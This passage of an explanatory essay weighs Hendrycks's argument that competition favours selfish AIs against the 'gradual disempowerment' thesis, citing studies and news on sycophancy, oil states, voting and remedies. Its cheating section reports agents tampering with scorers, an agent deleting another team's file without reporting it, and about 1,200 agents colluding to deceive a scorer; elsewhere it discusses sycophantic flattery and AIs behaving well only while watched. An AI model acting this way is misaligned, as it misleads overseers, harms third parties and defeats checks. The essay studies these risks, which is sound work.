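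Later experiments isolate the trait better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got flattering answers became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found that people preferred chatbots that agreed with their political views, and chose to talk to them over chatbots that disagreed.

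These experiments are the best evidence for Hendrycks's argument because they link flattery both to harm and to a greater willingness to use the AI. But they lasted for only one or a few conversations. People who enjoy flattery on the first day may find it useless after a month, especially if they rely on the AI for work. A company buying an assistant for its staff may also want franker answers than the staff would choose for themselves. The users who persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back that August may have missed its flattery, but they also missed its familiar personality.

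### Cheating on tasks

An agent cheats, or "hacks its reward", when it satisfies the measure of success without doing the job properly. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the count includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

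| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These estimates are rough, and Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the models differ enough for selection to act on the trait, and developers seem able to reduce it. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini comparison is not entirely fair, because "Flash" models are small and cheap, so Gemini 3.8 Flash is not a suitable ancestor for all the Gemini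 4 models. If newer models from the same company keep cheating less, the transmission part of the Price equation is reducing the trait, as the breeding argument predicts.

Testing whether selection favours harmful traits requires figures on which AI models people use. The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. According to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜*, a weekly Chinese ranking of models on the platform, OpenRouter handled 211 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November 2026. The newest version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accounted for 28% of them. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came fourth with 11.9 trillion, ahead of every American model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was fifth with 7.9 trillion.

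This appears at first to support Hendrycks's argument. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among those that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests, while OpenAI, whose models cheated least, has a modest share of the traffic.

Price could explain all of this. According to DoNews' ranking for the week to 1 November, use of the M3.1 Flash model fell from 13.7 trillion tokens a week to 6.2 trillion when the Chinese company MiniMax ended its free period, and to 3.4 trillion two weeks later. The price change apparently removed three-quarters of the traffic. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that the average price per token dropped by 83% between January and November. Habit matters too. DeepSeek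 let developers reach its newest version through the same connection as the old one, so they could switch without changing any code.

An example with invented numbers shows how price differences can make customers seem to favour cheating. Four models start with equal use. Two cheap ones cheat in 20% and 40% of runs, and their use grows by 30% and 20% respectively. Two expensive ones cheat in 2% and 10% of runs, and their use grows by 10% and 0%. In each price class the model that cheats less grows faster, so customers are selecting against cheating. Yet the average cheating rate, weighted by use, rises from 18% to 18.7%, because cheap models grow faster and happen to cheat more. People would meet slightly more cheating for the time being, as Hendrycks fears, but the rise would stop if cheap models came to cheat as rarely as expensive ones.

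Measuring spending instead of tokens gives a different result. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Anthropic, whose latest models cheat less than Google's, had therefore earned more for the previous eleven months. Tokens are a more natural measure of how far an AI has spread, but revenue funds the next generation of models and might better predict their traits. Neither comparison controls for ability, and Anthropic's models may have earned more for reasons unrelated to honesty.

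The evidence is clearer that cheating helps a model look good. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity problems. On average, they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer who compared pass rates would have undervalued the one model that didn't cheat, and a developer who trained on pass rates would have rewarded the others for cheating. Under the strictest warning against cheating, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

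This advantage lasts only until someone audits the results, and how buyers react then depends on who was harmed. A customer whose agent faked a test result has bought broken software and has a strong reason to leave. But in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it, so the person who gave the instruction still got the space. Customers will probably select against cheating that harms them much more reliably than cheating that harms someone else.

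Cheating can also spread without anyone choosing one model over another. Newsroom America reports Harvard-affiliated research in which 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of copying, so his argument covers this kind of spread. But the habit can have lasting effects only if it persists after the task, for example in notes that later agents read or in training data for later models.

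### Data that would settle the question

Much of the data needed to test whether competition favours models that cheat is already public. Gray Swan publishes its results for each model under an open licence, and OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* publishes usage figures under one too. A researcher could compare models of similar price and ability over several months. Within each group, the models that cheat more should gain users if Hendrycks is right and lose users if his critics are right, particularly after 1 December 2026, when Gray Swan's results made it easy for customers to find out which models cheat. The comparison would be most informative if it separated cheating that fools the customer from cheating that harms someone else.

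OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, however, because they can change models by editing a line of code, while a hospital that has built its records system around one company's AI can't. The token counts also need checking, because two news reports disagree. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives 210 trillion tokens for the week to 22 November, up 8.2% from the week before. That implies about 194 trillion for the earlier week, but DoNews reported 211 trillion.

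Evidence is missing on how flattery affects people's use of chatbots over months. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen users a slightly more or less flattering version of the same chatbot and recording who still uses it, and for what, half a year later. Only the companies that run large chatbots can do this. They already run shorter trials of this kind before releasing updates, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so some may already have part of the answer.

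## Whether institutions serve people because they need them

The case for gradual disempowerment depends on the claim that economies and states today treat people tolerably well mainly because they can't run without them. If law, habit or sympathy matters more, people could stop being useful and still keep much of their influence. The closest evidence comes from places that needed some people less than usual, or needed them for fewer things.

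### States that live on oil

A government that sells oil can manage without taxing most of its people. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier states" for governments that live largely on payments from abroad. Hazem Beblawi, who edited a book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani in 1987, stressed that the money goes straight to the state and that only a few people help to produce it. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe how scholars of the Middle East reversed an old slogan to get "no representation without taxation", meaning that rulers don't need to listen to people they don't need to tax.

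Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, such as those that live on oil revenue, to illustrate what could happen to governments that live on taxes from AI profits. The comparison fits because few people produce the wealth in either case. But oil replaces people only as taxpayers. An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, so the comparison tests only part of the premise that institutions serve people because they need them.

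Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each state's level of democracy from 0 to 10. Ross examined whether a state's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later, after accounting for its earlier score, its income, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower. For Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, that implies a score roughly 1.5 points lower than with no fuel exports.

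Mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. Farming employs far more people for the same value of exports, and the money mostly goes to private sellers. We would expect this pattern if governments listen to people because they need them.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how rich a country already is. Ross's model predicts what would happen if a country of twenty million people with no oil exports began to export $10 billion of oil a year:

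| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Ross observed that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. If rich democracies automate first, as seems likely, the oil evidence gives less reason to worry about them than about poorer countries.

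Ross also tried to find out why oil had this effect. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so the link between taxation and representation might explain that share. Higher government spending, which can buy off discontent, explained less. The tax effect faded within two or three years, which suggests that people respond to new taxes quickly or not at all.

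Ross's measure of taxes includes taxes on company profits, so a government that taxed AI companies would score highly on it. The finding therefore can't show what happens when a state taxes profits that hardly any workers helped to make.

### The dispute over the statistics

Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil. A fixed-effects model can address this problem by comparing each country with itself at other times, so that lasting differences between countries can't produce the result. Ross reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant in such a model.

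Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this objection central to *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They built a dataset going back to 1800 and, using fixed effects, found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They also judged that, of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, at most eight might have suffered politically from that reliance.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found that oil made little difference before the 1970s but strongly hindered moves to democracy from about 1980, even with fixed effects. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year. At a threshold of $500, the ratio was five to one. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had no comparison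 group. Most of the 53 became more democratic, but much more slowly than countries without oil.

The date matters because income from oil shifted to governments in the 1970s. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. This supports the premise better than Ross's original result does, because it ties the political change to the government's new revenue and not just to the presence of oil.

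Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied the reverse case, following 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, so comparing them with the trend among oil producers is more informative. After 15 years, the countries past their peak had gained about 9 percentage points on a democracy index relative to that trend, or about 13 points if they had peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy became more common.

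These governments may have become more accountable because they needed taxpayers again, or because they ran short of money to pay soldiers and supporters. The difference would matter if AI made states poorer, but Kulveit and colleagues expect states to have more money and need their citizens less. That would make an autocrat safer under either explanation.

Three of these studies share an author, but others have reached compatible results. In 2017 Lall corrected for missing data and found support for Andersen and Ross over Haber and Menaldo. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of many studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on three measures of democracy and freedom. Brooks and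 Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, consider the question unresolved, partly because researchers measure oil income badly.

Smith and Waldner, the most sceptical, think the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Several of these are tiny, and Smith and Waldner attribute their presence in the sample to survivorship bias, since a sample of existing states includes only those that lasted. They find no curse once they correct for this. The record elsewhere is mixed. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while producing plenty of oil, and oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

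Much of this evidence fits a narrower claim, that oil money helps whoever is already in charge. Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* finds no consensus that a curse exists but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Smith and Waldner suspect that oil has helped some young democracies survive. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that Guyana's recent discovery of an enormous amount of oil has not fundamentally changed its politics. If AI revenue works the same way, it will make dictatorships harder to remove and leave established democracies much as they were, at least while people still staff their armies and courts.

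### Being needed without being served

The Gulf states pose another problem for the premise. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and nearly all of the private workforce, but they can't vote, seldom become citizens, and usually have to leave if they lose their jobs. The citizens, whose labour these economies could mostly do without, get subsidised housing, free healthcare and secure government posts. The plantation economies of the American South and the Caribbean depended completely on enslaved people, but treated them worse than any oil state treats its citizens.

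So an institution can depend heavily on people and still treat them terribly. People fare better when they can withhold something the institution needs. A migrant worker whom an employer can replace next month has little to withhold. Gulf citizens can withhold their loyalty, which rulers need because they draw their officers and officials from the citizenry and because a discontented population might revolt.

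This changes the premise but doesn't refute it, because AI would weaken that kind of power too. Kulveit and colleagues describe revolution as people's last resort, and expect AI to help states predict unrest and stop it early. But the changed premise does mean that showing people are useful isn't enough to show they are safe, and that a group can do well long after its work has stopped mattering.

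### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on European history, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes and military service. A state that wanted a motivated army and a skilled workforce had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them.

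The rest of the historical record fits this explanation less well. The same British law excluded women under 30, including many who had made shells during the war. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any mass war. Prussia conscripted its men for a century, but for most of that time it gave the rich far more weight in elections to its parliament. The Soviet Union needed an enormous army but never held a free national election while the Communist Party was secure.

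The link between taxes and representation also has critics. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that the government account for its spending. Heavy taxes produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

Even where institutions serve people because they need them, the effect can take decades to appear. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. For most of that time, both governments ruled without free elections even though they needed educated workers.

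The end of conscription is a better test of what happens when a need disappears. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly on the argument that people old enough to fight were old enough to vote. It ended the draft in 1973, and teenagers kept the vote even though the army no longer needed to draft them. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and lowered its voting age later.

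Rights that people may have won because they were needed can therefore outlast the need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these young people still worked and paid taxes. They could add that two or three generations is short compared with the permanent loss they have in mind. Both replies are fair, but the case still counts against a quick reversal of rights.

### People who will never work again

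Norway looks like a counterexample to the rentier thesis. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* lists it with Canada and Denmark as a major oil producer that has remained a stable liberal democracy. Norway puts its oil revenue into a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value in a typical year, so the money benefits people who had no part in producing it.

However, Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil, and it has never come close to living on oil alone. In 1995 its fuel exports came to about 13% of GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Norwegians still do most of the work in Norway and pay high taxes on their earnings. Norway shows that a well-run democracy can handle a large income that doesn't come from its workers, but it doesn't show that such a democracy could do without its workers.

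Pensioners more closely resemble the people in Kulveit and colleagues' forecast. Rich countries spend a substantial share of their national income on retired people who will not work again. Self-interest explains some of this, because today's workers expect to be old one day and many would otherwise have to support their parents themselves. Pensioners also vote in large numbers. A fully automated economy would have no workers with these reasons to support others, but nearly every voter would be in the pensioners' position, which might make it easier to win political backing for support.

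Self-interest explains less of the care given to people born with severe disabilities. Many will never hold a job, and some can't vote in practice and have no relatives to campaign for them. Rich countries still spend a great deal on each of them, though the care is often imperfect. The simplest explanation is that enough voters, judges and nurses think it would be wrong not to care for them.

That protection has failed before. By August 1941 Nazi Germany had killed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people in gas chambers, after years of propaganda that described them as a burden on the healthy. The regime badly needed the rest of the population at the time, but this did not save the victims. Relatives and clergy protested, and Hitler halted that part of the programme, probably to keep public support for the war. Doctors and officials then continued the killing less openly. The victims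 had a little protection because the regime needed people who cared about them.

Societies today may look after people nobody needs only because the people who care about them are needed. The evidence can't settle this, because in every known society the people who care and the people who are needed are largely the same. It does show that sympathy affects decisions only through someone who can influence them. If humans still own the companies and hold the offices, as the critics of the 2025 paper expect, their sympathy could keep protecting people after human work disappears. If humans hold these positions only in name, that protection will depend on what the AIs do.

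### What the labour figures can show

If institutions were already starting to need people less, the change would probably appear first in pay. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's 60% share of American income as remarkably stable for over a century. By that measure, the economy still depended mostly on people when their paper appeared in January 2025. Other official measures show labour's share falling by several points after 2000, long before companies could use chatbots, so a further small fall would not by itself mean AI was replacing people.

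A steady or even rising figure wouldn't be very reassuring either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over tasks one after another. Wages rise for most of the period, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, but collapse before AI can do everything.

The labour share also doesn't measure how much an employer would lose without its workers, which is what gives them influence. Suppose a technician earns $50,000 for work that is worth $80,000 to a company. If nobody else could do the work, the company would lose $30,000 a year if she left. If an AI could do it for $55,000, the company would lose only $5,000. Her wage and labour's share of income haven't changed, but she has lost five-sixths of her bargaining power. A small group of irreplaceable workers might keep a great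 deal of power even as labour's total share fell.

For reasons like these, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much money AIs spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AIs. The last will be hard to define. If a manager approves 98 of every 100 recommendations from an AI, the company could report that a human made all the decisions or that the AI made nearly all of them. It would be more useful to know how often people overrule the AI.

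The long-run labour share data that Kulveit and colleagues used showed no sign that institutions had come to depend less on people. This is evidence that any such change was not yet far advanced, but its early stages could easily leave the labour share unchanged, and the measure is too coarse to settle what has happened since.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

One study, *Who's in Charge?*, looks directly at people giving up decisions to an AI. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors work. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

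In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment. It might also write a public comment for them that doesn't reflect what they think.

The team could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so it mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The team also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude wrote.

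| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

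The last column is not a subset of the one before it, because the team looked for signs of harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones. The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software, by far the most common use.

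Small classification errors matter a lot for events this rare. Over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, a generous standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Other errors lower the figure, because the screening missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

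The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025, though they stayed below 10%. The team couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started leaving ratings. Users rated potentially harmful conversations more favorably than average. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgment and there were signs that this had gone against their own values.

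None of this measures whether institutions need people. Under the study's definition, someone who sees the world accurately and acts on their own values isn't disempowered, even if they have no influence over anything. The study describes the scenario in the 2025 paper as more permanent and structural, because it narrows what people are able to do. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment either, unless the person needed it to understand the world or act on their values. A country could therefore score perfectly on the study's measures while AIs ran its economy. The sample also leaves out AI that works inside companies and governments, where most of the replacement that Kulveit and colleagues fear would happen.

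The study is more relevant to the influence people exert deliberately. The forest example ends with a comment to a planning authority. If many such comments reflected an AI's views, officials could consult the public faithfully and still learn little about what people wanted. The low rates suggest this was not yet common among Claude's users, at least in a severe form.

### The 2026 midterms

American voters had a chance to use that influence in November 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that they passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and those that favoured stricter safety rules did well. The industry's main group, Leading the Future, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered.

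In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $44.4 million of spending by safety groups and populist critics of AI and $27.9 million by groups on the industry's side, so this was not simply a case of voters defeating money. The industry had more available, since Leading the Future's best-known donors alone had given that group $75 million. All 11 candidates whom the populist groups opposed lost, but the Democrats won the election by a wide margin, so some of the 11 might have lost anyway.

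Observers also disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. People can name several major factors, though, so the result doesn't show that AI changed how they voted.

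The local measures are the clearest evidence because they put the question to voters directly. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 measures across ten states went against the industry. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. People noticed something they disliked about AI, organised against it and won. That is hard to reconcile with any version of gradual disempowerment in which resistance never starts.

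This result is consistent with the rest of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They expect voting to work while institutions still need people, and their critics expect it to keep working after that need ends, so both would have predicted this result. The companies still needed land, electricity and permits in places where people vote. Elon Musk responded to the results by saying that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Moving there would free companies from local voters, but they would still have to obey national governments, and the two sides disagree about whether those governments would still answer to voters.

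## What each argument asks laboratories and governments to do

Hendrycks proposes different remedies from Kulveit and colleagues because he sees a different cause. If selfish AIs spread because competition rewards them, as he argues, people can try to weed them out or weaken the competition. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will neglect people they no longer need. Weeding out bad AIs won't help much with that problem, so people would have to find some other source of influence.

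### Changing which AIs spread

Hendrycks calls for safety research that would help developers "cull unsafe AI agents". Culling would lower the fitness of dangerous agents. He says all his proposed methods have flaws.

Developers can start with what they reward in training, but rewards often backfire. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine and soon began pushing children in to rescue them. An AI that pursued a single moral theory could go wrong just as badly, so he suggests a "moral parliament", in which the AI simulates delegates for several theories and follows their decision. Each theory would get seats in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right, such as 40% for utilitarianism and 30% each for Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. If the utilitarians wanted to replace humans with happier digital beings and the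 Kantians objected, they could agree to keep the humans and make them as happy as possible. But with 60% of the seats, the utilitarians could win the vote without compromising.

Developers also can't use rewards to shape behaviour they never see. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly during official emissions tests and polluted more on the road, and a capable AI might likewise behave well until its release. Hendrycks therefore wants safeguards inside the AI. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that would check each action an agent considers and block the immoral ones, even when nobody is watching. It would have to be robust enough that the agent couldn't disable it. Developers could also inspect an AI's internals, perhaps with the help of other AIs, but he warns that the networks may remain too complex for people to understand.

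Even a reliable lie detector would miss some dangers, because an AI can be honest and wrong about itself. An AI that believed its dangerous plan was safe would pass the test. People misjudge themselves too, and in one survey that Hendrycks cites, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

He hopes that several imperfect safeguards will catch what the others miss, as masks and vaccines do in a pandemic. If three independent checks each miss 30% of unsafe agents, only 2.7% get past all three. But if the same trick defeats every check, 30% get through. Selection would tend to raise the share that gets through over time, because developers copy the agents that passed.

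Hendrycks would also withhold rights from AIs for several decades and avoid building AIs that can suffer or that deserve rights. An AI with a right not to be switched off would be much harder to remove from the population. He thinks people and AIs might someday share society fairly, but fears that granting rights early would leave people unable to correct their mistakes. He expects some AIs to take on human traits that arouse compassion, so governments might grant the rights anyway. To avoid building AIs that suffer, developers would also need to be able to tell which ones would.

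### The AI Leviathan

Some dangerous AIs will escape these safeguards, and Hendrycks thinks the best defence against them may be other AIs. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that humans, unlike many other social animals, band together to stop the strongest individual from dominating the group. Hendrycks proposes that cooperative AIs, with human help, band together in the same way to restrain any AI that tries to seize power. He calls this coalition an AI Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up power in return for protection.

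The coalition works only while no AI is stronger than all the others combined. An AI with 30% of the total power would face opponents with 70%, but one with 51% could ignore them. Hendrycks points out that power is often very unequal, and gives the example of eight billionaires who own as much as the poorer half of humanity. The members might also collude against people, so he would make them depend on human wellbeing, though he doubts this would last. A Leviathan would also require AIs to cooperate with one another on humans' behalf, and by his own argument they would have little reason to do so.

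### Ending the competition

Regulation and treaties come closest to addressing the cause Hendrycks identifies. He would regulate AI much as the United States regulates aircraft, whose designs need official approval before they enter service. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over twenty years. But regulators wrote many of those rules after crashes, and he thinks AI rules have to come before a disaster. He also wants companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". Arms-control treaties give him some hope that rivals can cooperate, although he acknowledges that the weapons they cover are still a serious danger.

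Hendrycks's later work relies more on threats. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. It also calls on governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. The paper keeps the earlier aim of restraining a race between states, but it encourages states to compete in adopting AI, which the 2023 paper treats as a source of the danger.

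### Keeping influence without being needed

Kulveit and colleagues put their proposals into four groups, starting with measurement. Besides the economic measures, they suggest tracking how much popular culture people still make, how deep people's relationships with AIs become, and how complicated laws are getting. They also want tests of whether AIs can move people emotionally or invent new ideologies, because most existing tests concern science and mathematics. Some of these measures would need careful baselines, since tax law, for instance, was hard to understand long before AI.

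"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes limits on AI. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AIs from owning assets or taking part in markets, and tax AI revenue progressively, using some of the money to subsidise human participation. The paper calls such limits stopgaps because they sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and the incentive to evade them grows as more benefits are lost.

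Suppose the law requires a person to approve every loan a bank makes. Ignoring the law would save the bank $300,000 a year but carry a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, which is $500,000 on average, so the bank obeys. If better AI doubles the saving to $600,000, the bank gains by breaking the law, even though the law hasn't changed. The government could raise the fine, but society would then give up more each year to keep people involved, and other countries might not make the same sacrifice.

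Kulveit and colleagues also suggest giving people more power through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for individuals. They warn that more direct democracy might not help, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

Finally, they call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values and influence in a whole society of people and AIs. This would draw on fields such as ecology and institutional economics. It is their least specific proposal, but their diagnosis makes it the most important, because using one institution to protect people from another shifts the burden, and a lasting solution has to work for all institutions together. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" and that they don't even have an appealing picture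 of success, but they still think people can intervene now. For governments, the paper offers some temporary rules and many research questions.

In July 2025 several of the paper's authors helped organise a Vancouver workshop on what a stable society might look like after AGI. Its title, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria: Are There Any Good Ones?*, suggests how open the question still was. The follow-up studies have made the most progress on measurement. The paper called for monitoring how deployed AIs influence their users, and *Who's in Charge?* did a version of this with Claude's conversations. It is much harder to measure whether a government or a company still needs people.

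### Where the remedies conflict

AI delegates are supposed to help people keep up with institutions that move at machine speed, but they could also replace the people they represent. Suppose a city consults 10,000 residents about a new road. Only 200 would write in themselves, but delegates submit comments for all 10,000 overnight. The city has heard from fifty times as many people if the delegates asked their owners first. If the delegates guessed from old messages, the city hasn't heard from any of the residents, even if the guesses were accurate.

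Competition would sometimes favour delegates that guess what their owners want over those that ask. A delegate that waits for its owner to wake up may lose a flat to one that signs the lease at 3 a.m. Delegates would also need permission to spend money and make contracts, which is hard to combine with strict limits on AIs in markets. A law could let them act only in their owners' names and within limits their owners set. People would then keep their legal authority, but they would not necessarily follow what their delegates do.

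The Leviathan would create a similar problem. If it worked, it would protect people from selfish AIs, but AIs would also do much of the work of keeping order. Governments would then depend even less on human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

Safety research can also speed up the replacement of humans. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz predicts that AI would spread further and sell better if laboratories moved resources from raw capability to alignment and safety. He calls this a win for everyone. The shift would help with the problem Hendrycks describes if trustworthy agents displaced selfish ones. But employers will hand over the most work to the AIs they trust most, so the shift could also bring about the gradual disempowerment described in the 2025 paper sooner. This is still a poor reason to prefer untrustworthy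 AIs, because they would cause both problems.

The two programmes agree most clearly about property, since denying AIs rights and restricting what they can own would lead to similar laws. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a warning from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Banning AIs from owning property would make this harder, which is relevant both to the worry that such agents would multiply and to the worry that an economy of them could do without people.

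### The push to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, Mowshowitz reports. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

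Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does. Hendrycks wants governments to end this kind of competition. But the letter cites neither his paper nor the 2025 one. It is about AI research advancing faster than humans can control it, and does not cover selection among AIs or institutions that no longer need people.

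Fortune (2026) described the letter's language as careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, thought the letter played down the danger. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could restrain AIs that improve themselves. Mowshowitz defended the wording, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

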